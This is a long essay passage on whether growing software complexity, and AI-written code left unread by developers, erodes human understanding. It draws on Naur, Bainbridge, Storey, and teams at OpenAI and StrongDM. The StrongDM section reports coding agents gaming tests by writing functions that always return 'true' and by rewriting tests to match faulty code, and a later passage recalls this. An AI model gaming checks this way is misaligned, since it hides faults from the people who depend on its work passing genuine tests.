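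Leveson describes their methods in *Learning from the Past to Face the Risks of Today*, a column in Communications of the ACM. A small group designed the overall structure and the interfaces, and everyone else had to follow its design. Programmers checked the interfaces early, using simple stand-ins for modules not yet written. Whenever they changed the code, they changed the specification to match. Boards with members from every affected area reviewed changes. NASA and its contractors altered the requirements more than 2,000 times before the first flight in 1981. The project deliberately avoided depending on any one programmer. When engineers found an error, they also corrected whatever had allowed it through and searched the rest of the program for similar ones.

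No software error ever destroyed a Shuttle, although some nearly caused the loss of expensive hardware. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes NASA's estimates from near the end of the programme, which put the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 90 per flight and the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent at 1 in 4,400. By these figures, such errors accounted for about 2% of the risk.

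But James Orr, who worked on the program, reports that it still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors at the time of the 1986 Challenger accident, which software did not cause. If the program was about as long then as it was a decade later, it had at least 0.7 errors per thousand lines, not much better than Holzmann's ordinary rate. In a 1981 simulator session, the Shuttle's four main computers all froze because they were running the same faulty program. A separate backup system took over, as designed. In space, astronauts or Mission Control could usually step in when the software went wrong. The Shuttle's safety therefore depended both on having few errors and on being able to survive them.

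Leveson's example shows that reliable software is possible, but one success cannot show which methods were responsible. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues make the same objection to researchers who study organisations with good safety records and credit whatever practices they find there. The example is also subject to Leveson's warning, in *Safety-III*, that past success shows a procedure to be safe only under the conditions people have already met.

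The Shuttle's methods were also expensive. Even counting the support software, the Shuttle had one person for about every 6,600 lines. At that rate, Visual Studio's 55 million lines would need more than 8,000 people.

### Failures that cross module boundaries

Dividing a system into modules creates boundaries at which people can misunderstand one another. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors in the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Among safety-related interface errors, the most common underlying flaw was that engineers had not adequately identified or understood the interface. Poor communication between hardware and software teams contributed, as did missing documentation of how the hardware behaved.

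The Shuttle team came close to a disaster of this kind in 1984. To release the booster rockets, the flight computers had to send an "arm" command and then a "fire" command to an electronic switching unit. If two software modules ran in the same 40-millisecond cycle, they upset the timing between the commands. Orr blames the accumulation of changes since the first flight and estimates that the problem had a 1 in 6 chance of occurring. The engineers believed that the switching unit would tolerate the altered timing, but a test they requested showed that it would not. With a launch only hours away, NASA stopped the preparations and corrected the software.

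Supporters of the engineers' view propose several protections against such failures. One is a contract for each interface that specifies what other modules must do and what the module guarantees in return, including how quickly it will respond and what it will do if it cannot. Parnas's line-storage module had a simple version of this, in which an improper request from another module triggered an error-handling routine. Intrado's module gave no such signal when its counter ran out. However, a contract can cover only the situations its writers think of.

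Monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted, as when TCS noticed that too few 911 calls were reaching their destination. But it helps only if there is time to act, and monitors have gaps. In Leveson's missile example, the launch station reports whether it is connected to a simulator or a live interceptor, so that operators don't confuse a test with a real launch. When the connection changes, a test command could reach the live station before the report arrives.

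Engineers can also limit coupling, so that trouble spreads slowly or not at all. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow treated tight coupling as a fixed feature of whole industries, when engineers can usually choose how much of it to build in. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, restricts how controllers pass aircraft between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that people have time to correct a mistake. Leveson and colleagues believe this design is why air traffic control is so safe.

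Even there, someone has to consider how the parts interact. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may avoid one danger and fly towards a plane taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot cannot see enough to prevent this, so the people who design the airport's procedures must.

Loose coupling often means accepting a less efficient system. Leveson and colleagues observed in 2009 that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, which had helped to keep it safe but had also brought air traffic close to gridlock. The Space Shuttle's computers had so little memory that its engineers had to limit new features and divide the software into small pieces. Leveson points out that engineers today have no such limit and must find another way to impose that discipline.

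## The view that AI makes the loss of understanding worse

Dividing a system into modules means that no one has to understand all of it, but someone still has to understand each module. Critics of AI-written code say that AI undermines this understanding, because developers can now add a working module without learning how it works. Many of them start from an argument about programming that is much older than AI coding tools.

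### Programming as theory building

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main thing programmers produce is knowledge in their own heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. To have Newton's theory, for example, a student must not only recite his laws but also see that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet.

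Naur drew on his own and his colleagues' experience with large programs. In one case, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. B had the annotated code, a long written discussion of the design, and A's advice. Even so, B several times proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. Members of A spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

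Another case concerned a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who had worked on it since its design could diagnose faults with little more than the annotated code and what they remembered. The customers' programmers had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the original programmers easily solved.

According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why the part is as it is, and how best to change it when the world changes. The lack of this last ability explains what went wrong with the compiler. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all work, but only someone with the theory can tell which ones suit the design. Naur thought no document could convey this ability, because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something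 the program already does. He believed nobody could write rules for such resemblances, any more than for recognising a face or the taste of a wine.

On this view, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and it dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Newcomers can keep a program alive by working closely with people who have its theory, much as a music student learns from a teacher. But Naur held that rebuilding the theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and he advised a team in that position to throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch.

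His evidence supports a weaker claim, because he chose both cases himself and group B did end up with the compiler it wanted. He also warned that a revived theory might differ from the original, so he evidently expected a new team to arrive at some theory of an old program. His cases do show that good documentation can be inadequate for capable and motivated readers, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace a departed team with better records.

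### When an AI writes the code

The programs that Weizenbaum described in the 1970s became opaque over years, as the programmers who understood them left. If a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself, produces a program and the developer accepts it without studying it, no one understands the program even when it is new. In Naur's terms, such a program would be dead from the start, however well it worked.

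AI doesn't have to cause this loss of understanding. Naur's "theory" is knowledge of how a program handles some part of the world, and a developer can acquire it without writing any of the code, by planning the structure, reading the code and arguing with the agent about it. The danger is that the developer can now skip all of this and still get a program that runs.

It is disputed whether the AI could hold the theory instead of the programmer. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) notes that, if Naur is right, a coding agent cannot learn a theory that exists mainly in somebody's head, so the programmer alone must hold it. It also describes the contrary view that well-written prose can convey a program's theory very effectively. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects Naur's claim outright. It argues that, because a coding agent remembers nothing between sessions,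 the theory has to be stored elsewhere, mostly in the code, where anyone can inspect and run it.

Naur's compiler example counts against this proposal, because the facilities that group B overlooked were already in the code. But trained neural networks now recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written down rules for doing so, so the examples in Naur's argument about rules no longer show that a machine couldn't grasp the resemblances that matter when a program changes. Still, if only the AI held the theory, the developers would depend on it to explain their own system to them, much as the factory customers depended on somebody else.

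### Storey's three debts

Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, applied Naur's idea to AI in a widely discussed blog post. She had taught an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

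In an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026), Storey says she had encouraged her students to use AI to move faster, and it did help them get products to users quickly. They ran into trouble when user feedback called for changes. On one team, a single student had supervised the AI while the others lost touch with the code. That student didn't properly understand it either, and admitted that every attempted change broke something else.

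In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey distinguishes three problems that the students had treated as one when they complained about messy code. Technical debt consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt builds up in people when a team loses shared understanding faster than it renews it. Intent debt builds up in documents, tests and other records when they leave out the system's goals, its constraints or the reasons for a decision. If nobody at Intrado had recorded why the log counter stopped at 40 million, for instance, that would have been intent debt.

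The debts make one another worse. A newcomer who cannot find out what a system is for will struggle to understand it, and developers who don't understand a system make poor changes that leave the code harder to understand. Storey expects AI to shift the balance between the debts, because it can reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests while the other two grow unnoticed. Writing code by hand, even badly, requires a person to form at least a partial idea of how it works, whereas accepting generated code does not. Storey also cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", the habit of adopting an AI's answers with little scrutiny. They found that it raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong, so a team may believe it understands its system better than it does.

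The student team illustrates all this but is weak evidence for it. The students were working fast to meet milestones, and Storey acknowledges that their code may also have been messy. There was no similar team working without AI to compare them with, and many student projects stalled at a similar point before AI could write code.

Some of these objections do not apply to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) account of his own experience, since he was neither a beginner nor part of a team. He had been asking AI for entire features and adding them without reviewing the code. This worked "surprisingly well", but he got lost in his own projects and no longer had a firm idea of what they could do. Each new feature became harder to think about, and eventually he could not decide with confidence what to build next.

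Storey's post suggests requiring that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes into use. Her paper proposes having an agent rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design, now that code takes so little effort to produce. This resembles Naur's idea of discarding a program and starting afresh, but Naur expected the new team to gain its theory by solving the problem itself. People who watch an agent solve it a second time may learn no more than they did the first time.

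### What practitioners report

By the autumn of 2026 many other developers had written about the same experience. In October, Theocharis Tavantzis and colleagues, including Storey, published *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, a review of what practitioners had written outside academic journals. They searched Google and the main platforms where developers publish, followed up references, added items they already knew of and used an AI model to look for more. They found 135 candidates, kept 92 after checking relevance, and narrowed those to 76 after scoring each for qualities such as the author's expertise and the evidence offered. Of the 76, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. They then extracted statements about causes, consequences and remedies and grouped them into themes.

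Practitioners blame cognitive debt partly on AI writing code faster than a team can understand it. They also say that the code looks polished, which discourages scrutiny, and that deadlines add pressure to accept it. Code review used to spread knowledge through conversation, but reviewers with more code than they can read closely end up only confirming that it works. One writer pointed out that when a senior engineer leaves, some of their understanding survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, whereas whatever an AI worked out during a session is lost when the session ends.

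They also say that, as a result, engineers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, knowledge of the difficult areas concentrates in a few people, and new recruits have nobody to ask why the code is as it is. According to one account, a failure that takes ten minutes to fix when someone understands the system becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation when no one does". Other writers mention anxiety, fading skills and the discovery that they can't do their jobs without a subscription to an AI service.

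Some teams try to prevent this by keeping each change small enough to review in one sitting. One source describes an agent that quizzes developers about the code it generated and blocks them from saving that code to the project until they can explain it.

These accounts show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers published no counts because people who write blog posts about AI may be unusually keen on it or hostile to it. The search terms, which included "cognitive debt", "loss of understanding" and "lack of understanding", also biased the sample. They were bound to find people who had noticed a loss and likely to miss teams that had used AI for a year without trouble. The sources are not fully independent either. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post, and many were responses to it, though the researchers excluded those that only restated her position.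 The review is most useful as a list of things to test, and controlled experiments can test some of them.

### The ironies of automation

Operators of automated systems lose practice too, as developers do. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the operators of automated factories and aircraft and described their problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that they can't work out how to automate. The operator's job becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

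An experienced operator controls a process with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and sets it swinging. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may be a novice again when it fails. The operator then needs more skill than normal, because something unusual has happened. Knowledge of how the process works also fades, and the operator lacks a feel for its current state. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do so.

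Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse operators, as several thousand alarms later confused Intrado's night staff. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. If managers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is unclear how a person could judge whether those decisions are right.

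Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

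*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to people who supervise AI agents. It says that agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Studies it cites found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence about fading skills comes from other kinds of work.

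Bainbridge's operators are also an imperfect comparison for developers reviewing code, who can usually stop and think. Bainbridge called people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her argument applies more strongly to the engineer on call when the software fails at night. Intrado's operators could at least call in engineers who were able to find the fault. If an AI wrote the code and nobody studied it, those engineers may know no more about it than the operators do.

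There is still little evidence about the next generation. The technology company Infobip surveyed 96 former interns. According to LeadDev's article, those who interned in the years before AI rated their growth in technical skill at 2.50 points on average, compared with 1.56 for those who came later. But the survey apparently measured growth from the start of the internship to the present, which gave the earlier interns years longer to improve.

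### Understanding less and delegating more

The loss of understanding may also reinforce itself. Suppose a developer needs to change a part of a program that an AI wrote. Learning how it works would take an afternoon, and asking the AI to make the change takes a few minutes. The developer asks the AI, which adds more code that the developer doesn't know, so the developer has even more reason to delegate next time. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* raises the possibility that uncritical acceptance is a result of cognitive debt as well as a cause, but says that this "remains to be investigated".

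A similar loss of understanding has happened in accounting. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a firm in northern Europe that had used a program for seven years to keep track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The work is intricate because an asset's yearly loss of value can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, and small mismatches build up over time. When the firm withdrew the program to simplify its computer systems, experienced accountants found they could no longer do the work and had to relearn it on the job. One of them said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things".

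The researchers worked out how this had happened from 25 interviews with 16 people. Relying on the program made both the accountants and the firm complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what the program was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked the results less carefully. As their skills declined, they needed the program more. The researchers compare this with drinking coffee to make up for poor sleep, which relieves the tiredness but delays dealing with its cause. Workers and managers may not notice the decline while the software is running. This firm discovered it because of an unrelated decision about computer systems.

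The study covers one firm and relies on people's memories; it did not measure their skills before and after. The accountants also regained their skills, though with difficulty. The program was ordinary software written for the task, so this kind of loop evidently doesn't require modern AI.

The clearest sign among software developers is that they delegate more to AI over time. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). One compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for their daily commute. Some used Claude mainly for work they knew little about, where they were least able to spot a mistake. Others worried about losing the skills they needed to judge its code. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of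 their work.

The models were also improving over this period, and people will delegate more to a better tool whether or not they understand less. To show that the loop exists, researchers would have to follow developers over time and find that those who lost the most understanding went on to delegate the most. Mitchell and colleagues point to another possible loop. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, so if people approve work carelessly, their approvals may train future models to produce more work like it.

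### The objection from libraries

Developers have always depended on code they didn't understand, which is an obvious objection to this view. They build programs from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code by other people, and for years they have copied answers from the website Stack Overflow. Storey and the review both accept this, but argue that AI has changed the scale and speed at which unfamiliar code accumulates, and that teams find the resulting gap in their understanding hard to detect. Their argument depends partly on how much code AI adds, which has to be measured.

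A better reply is that a team is supposed to understand its own code, but not the inside of the libraries it uses. A library is a module in Parnas's sense, and the point of using one is not having to know what is inside. Somebody else usually maintains it, and thousands of other users may already have found its faults. AI-generated code often goes inside the team's own modules, which colleagues will assume the team understands. As one practitioner in the review wrote, "normally you trust that the author understands their own code", and with AI that trust is no longer safe.

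This reply doesn't cover all AI-written code. A developer can put generated code behind a narrow interface and treat it much like a library, though it has no other users to find its faults. Willison thinks that for many simple features, such as fetching data and presenting it in a standard format, a developer can guess how the code works and confirm it at a glance. He worries when the core of an application becomes a black box. The objection from libraries is therefore convincing for code at the edges of a system, but much less so for code that everything else depends on.

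Other critics say that cognitive debt is just a new name for poor engineering, since clear specifications and rigorous reviews would prevent it. In a follow-up post, Storey agreed in principle but argued that AI changes the incentives by making code so easy to produce that a program can change faster than people can understand it. She wrote that even disciplined teams would have to hold themselves back deliberately. This would be hard for companies that adopted AI because they wanted to work faster.

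## The view that AI can make software easier to understand, or make reading it unnecessary

Developers who are optimistic about AI make three claims about understanding software. One is that AI can explain unfamiliar code. Another is that AI makes tests, documentation and rewriting so easy that teams can remove complexity they used to put up with. The boldest is that people should write the requirements, check the results and leave the code unread, as most programmers already do with compiler output. Explanations and tidier code would help people understand their programs, but leaving code unread means giving up some of that understanding and relying on checks of the results.

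### Explanations on demand

A programmer who inherits one of the orphaned programs that Weizenbaum described has nobody to ask about it. The documentation, if there is any, covers only the questions its writers thought of. An AI model can read the code in minutes and answer the programmer's own questions, including follow-ups.

Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, report that many developers use AI this way. In August 2026 they invited 4,000 Microsoft developers to say in a survey whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. They used three AI models to sort 331 answers into themes that two of the researchers had approved. About 45% of the answers described familiar work done faster. Another 37% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12% described new work that exists because of AI,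 such as directing agents. The rest named no particular task.

More than a third of the answers mentioned understanding or learning something faster. One developer could learn a new codebase in 30 minutes instead of several days. Others used AI to understand old code, or to find out how a feature worked without asking the colleague who knew it. The researchers classed quicker comprehension as familiar work done faster, so in their view AI mostly gave developers an understanding they could have reached anyway. One developer was glad to troubleshoot "without bothering my boss or my peers". That saves everyone time, but asking colleagues is also one way that knowledge spreads through a team.

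Fewer than 9% of those invited responded, and 89% of the respondents included in the analysis already said AI helped them "quite a bit" or "a lot". The survey also recorded what developers believed without testing whether they had understood the code correctly. Someone who thinks they understand a codebase after half an hour may find that they don't when they try to change it. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite an earlier trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up.

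In a small experiment, Willison gave an image-generating model the code changes between two versions of his tool Showboat and asked for a webcomic explaining the new feature. The model drew six panels about a man on a boat who used to finish his documents alone and now broadcasts each step to an audience. Willison decided the comic wasn't good enough to publish with the release notes. He could judge it because Showboat was his own project. Someone who asks an AI about a 30-year-old payroll system can't check the answer from memory, and has to test it by using it to predict what the program will do and then running the program.

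Other developers ask for the explanation before the code exists. Nathan Baschez, whom Willison quotes, has the AI write two versions of its plan, a technical one for itself and an entertaining essay to build his own intuition. Geoffrey Litt, in a talk Willison attended, proposed "Understand to participate" as a standard for how much a developer needs to know. By this standard, a developer should understand the work well enough to keep contributing ideas to it, but doesn't need to know every line.

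An explanation drawn from the code also can't remove what Storey calls intent debt. An AI model could probably have found the limit in Intrado's program, but its explanation of why a programmer chose that number would have been a guess.

### Cheaper repairs

Managers tend to postpone the tidying needed under Lehman's law, but AI could make it quick. One of the Microsoft developers faced a similar decision about web pages that needed about 80 hours of tedious updates by hand, which the developer would never have done. Writing a script to make the updates would have taken about 30 hours without AI, too long for a job that could be left undone. With AI, it took an hour. Another developer now rewrites old functions as a side project, whereas the team once had to set aside time and people for this work. About 13% of the answers described jobs that developers could have done before but had put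 off.

The engineer Charity Majors wrote, in a passage Willison quoted in June 2026, that lines of code went from being treasured to "disposable and regenerable, practically overnight". If she is right, a team that inherits a tangled program no longer has to either live with it or spend a year replacing it. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reached a similar conclusion after studying a compiler written by AI. In Willison's summary, Lattner expects AI to take over manual rewrites and translation between programming languages, and design and stewardship to become more important as a result.

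*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI tried to automate the cleanup of a product written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex copied patterns from the existing code, including bad ones, so the code gradually became less consistent. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down rules for good code and set agents to look regularly for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The team also had Codex write its own versions of some library functions when the public library's behavior was hard to inspect. This partly answers the objection about libraries, because AI can make it easier to depend on fewer of them.

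But the agent itself had created the mess that took up those Fridays. When code takes little effort to write, it is easier both to remove complexity and to add it, and a team under pressure to release features may add more than it removes. Rewriting an old program also requires somebody to decide which of its behaviours to keep. If an AI had generated tests from Intrado's code and then rewritten the program to pass them, the new version might well have stopped at 40 million calls too.

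### Teams that do not read their code

By February 2026, five months after it started, the OpenAI team had about a million lines of code and had grown from three engineers to seven. That is over 140,000 lines per engineer, more than 20 times the ratio for the Space Shuttle's software. The engineers may review a change but don't have to. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product, and the team estimated that building it took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken.

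An engineer on the team describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it, has other agents review it and revises it until they approve it. Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a web browser and read its logs. When fixing a bug, it can record videos of the failure and the repaired version. Engineers can set measurable targets, such as starting the service in under 800 milliseconds. They also turn users' complaints into criteria a change must meet, and judge the results.

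The team also controls the code's structure without reading it line by line. Each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, and code in one layer may depend only on the layers before it. Automatic checks on every change reject code that breaks this rule. They enforce the kind of limit Parnas wanted on how much one module depended on the details of another. But the purpose is different. Lopopolo says the team arranges the code mainly so that Codex can follow it, and accepts that people may not like its style. In Rosenberg's terms, the team is making the program clear to the agent that changes it. Lopopolo adds that the team doesn't know how well the design will stay coherent over years.

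StrongDM, which makes software that controls who may use a company's computer systems, goes further. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes the rules of its three-person AI team, under which people must neither write nor review code. The AI agents writing the code soon found ways around ordinary tests. For example, they wrote code that always returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite them to match faulty code.

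To address this, the team described complete user tasks, which it calls scenarios, and often stored them outside the code that the agents work on so that the agents would not see them. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures the share of all attempts that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the agents built working imitations of services that StrongDM's product connects to, including Slack and Google Docs. Such imitations are becoming common. Amazon released an imitation of its own cloud services in November 2026, and Willison notes that a swarm of agents made 29,684 changes to it in its first three weeks, or about 1,400 a day.

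StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the company's code to the "opaque weights" of a trained AI model, meaning that the team deliberately judges it only by what it does. Willison (2026), who visited the team, remarked in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that this was a surprising choice for security software. The percentage of satisfactory attempts is also an awkward measure for such a product, since an intruder needs only one failure. McCarthy gives no figures for how the software has performed for customers. He says that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room to improve, a cost that made Willison doubt how many businesses could copy the approach.

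William Martin, a developer who used to review code by hand, now has a rule against reading any of it. His example in *Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) is a service that supplies live American football scores. He would write down what users need and then check whether the scores match the game, whether answers arrive within 200 milliseconds and whether any passwords have leaked into the logs. Agents write the detailed tests, one AI model writes the code, and others review it. Martin's own work is to write the requirements and try out the finished product as a user would. He admits that software can pass these checks and still need fixing. He also regrets losing code review as a way for people to learn a codebase and keep up with their colleagues' work, which teams now have to arrange in some other way.

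### How an agent differs from a compiler

People who don't read the code an agent writes often compare the agent to a compiler, which produces machine instructions that hardly anyone looks at. If plain English requests are the next step up from programming languages, reading the code in between seems like a habit programmers no longer need.

*Worth Reading* (2026), a networking blog's reply to this argument, objects that compilers are deterministic (the same input always produces the same output) and that decades of use have removed nearly all their bugs. Neither is true of coding agents. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) adds that a compiler works through a series of small, well-defined steps, so an engineer can find the one that went wrong. A language model has no such steps to inspect.

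Determinism matters less than it seems, because a deterministic agent still has to decide whatever the request leaves out. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write code that gives every emergency call a number and records it in a log, but doesn't specify what should happen if the numbers run out. One agent might make the numbering restart from zero, another might set a limit too high for any call centre to reach, and another might make the system stop taking calls. An agent that chose the last of these every time would be deterministic and still dangerous. A compiler doesn't have to make this choice. If the source code tells the program to stop at 40 million, the language's rules define what that means, and any correct compiler will produce machine instructions that do it.

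Compilers preserve only what the language defines, which occasionally causes trouble. Cryptographic code, for example, should take the same time whatever data it handles. A password check that stops at the first wrong character runs slightly longer when more characters are right, so an attacker who can time it precisely can work out the password one character at a time. Most programming languages give programmers no way to require constant timing, and until recently programmers had no good way to make a compiler produce it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, treats this as a rare exception. A request to an AI in ordinary English leaves most of the program's behaviour undefined in the same way.

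In *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, Josh Bleecher Snyder (2026), an engineer at the hosting company exe.dev, describes using AI agents to build a DNS server, the kind of program that turns a web address into the location of a machine. The server had to run in several parts of the world and give the same answers everywhere. He sketched a design, had several agents each build the entire system, and answered their questions. He then asked new agents to compare the finished versions, and found that the first agents had made many important decisions differently without asking him.

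One concerned how the regional servers stay up to date. Each asks the central database for everything added since the last entry it received. This fails if the company has to restore the database to an earlier state, because a regional server may then hold entries that the central database no longer has. The agents noticed the problem and solved it in "wildly different ways". Bleecher Snyder eventually gave each row a random label identifying the version of history it belonged to. A regional server whose label doesn't match discards its copy and fetches everything again.

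He repeated the process twice, each time writing down the decisions that had turned out to matter, before building the version he meant to keep. He calls an agent "better" than a compiler because it can work on everything from strategy to machine code. His account supports that claim, but not the idea that people can hand over a request and ignore the result. He learned a great deal about his system by comparing versions, and much of it was the kind of knowledge Naur called a theory.

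An agent's job is more like a compiler's when somebody has already written an exact specification. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the software company Cursor had a swarm of agents build their own version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor withheld the original code and its tests, then judged the result with a separate test suite. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler for the C language. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines for $20,000, and that the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Lattner, in a review for the company Modular, points out that a compiler has unusually clear criteria for success. SQLite's manual, meanwhile, describes a program that people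 had already built and used for years, and a team making something new rarely has such a detailed specification.

Defenders of unread code can make their case without the compiler comparison, because people already rely on others' work with no guarantee that it preserves their meaning. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) compares an agent to another team in a large company. If that team supplies an image-resizing service, he reads its instructions, uses it, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. He has begun to treat agents the same way for simple features, even in software that other people use. This makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a human team, has no reputation to protect. He also worries that each success makes him slightly more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't.

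Addy Osmani, who helps to build a coding tool, agrees that nobody can certify an agent as they could older code generators, because an agent doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) argues that trust has to come from the checks around the agent instead. Osmani expects each industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust it. How soon that happens would depend on what it costs to check unread code and to undo failures the checks miss. A person would still have to take responsibility for releasing each change.

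### Ewerlöf's objection

The engineer Alex Ewerlöf doubts that checks can replace understanding in most paid work. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, an essay from September, attacks a slogan popular among AI companies. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had called coding "largely solved", as the blogger Ben Wilson reports. Ewerlöf has built AI tools himself and accepts unread code in four cases:

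- software that people write for their own use;
- prototypes that show whether an idea can work;
- throwaway automation whose results people can check directly;
- cyberattacks, where the attacker wants to cause harm and points the risk at somebody else.

Nobody loses much if a prototype or a personal tool fails. Willison similarly approves of unread code where a bug hurts only the person who asked for it. Ewerlöf names healthcare, finance, aviation and power plants as fields where failure matters more, but treats the difference as a matter of degree. How much effort a team should put into understanding its code depends on how many people a failure would reach, whether it would spread, whether anything would contain it, and how soon somebody would notice. Intrado's software did badly on all four counts in the 911 outage.

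Ewerlöf also argues that most of the cost of running software lies in maintenance, reliability and security, so making code cheaper to create leaves most of the work to be done. He thinks agents seem good at programming because developers feed error messages back to them until most of the errors are "solved or hidden". StrongDM's agents hid errors this way when they wrote functions that always returned "true". McCarthy's team noticed and changed its tests, which suggests that a careful team can catch hidden errors without reading all the code.

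His main argument is that a person has to answer for what an AI does, because an AI can't pay a fine or go to prison, and that "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand". The quoted claim is too strong as a statement about blame, since the FCC fined CenturyLink for a failure inside Intrado's equipment. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) uses StrongDM as its example and warns that existing regulation isn't ready for software that no person has reviewed.

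Ewerlöf's argument is stronger when applied to repairs. CenturyLink was accountable for the outage but depended on Intrado to end it. Martin would reply that the tool that made a bug can also fix it. That is often true, but somebody must still know when the agent's repair is wrong and have another way to restore the service if the agent can't. A fault in StrongDM's software might lock its customers' staff out or let an intruder in, so those customers could not wait or start again as a team building a prototype can.

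## Whether growing complexity defeats engineers and operators

Critics of complex software and the engineers who answer them were arguing decades before AI wrote any code, so their claims are best tested on ordinary software. The critics' argument requires that software is getting more complex, that the extra complexity makes it harder to understand, and that this difficulty is what causes large systems to fail. Researchers have studied each claim, though seldom on the same programs.

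### Tests of Lehman's law

Large programs grow over time. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, had about 176,000 lines when version 1.0 came out in 1994. The Linux news site Phoronix counted 27.8 million at the start of 2020, and the total passed 40 million in January 2025. These totals include comments and documentation. More than half of the code is drivers for particular devices, and any one computer needs only a few of them, so someone running Linux on a laptop depends on a small part of the code.

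It is harder to say whether complexity has grown too. Lehman's law of increasing complexity predicts that it will unless people work to hold it down. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviews four decades of research on this law and Lehman's seven others. All nine entries in its table of tests on open-source software support Lehman's claims that programs in use keep changing and growing, but eight count against the law of increasing complexity. The exception is a qualitative review of eight projects.

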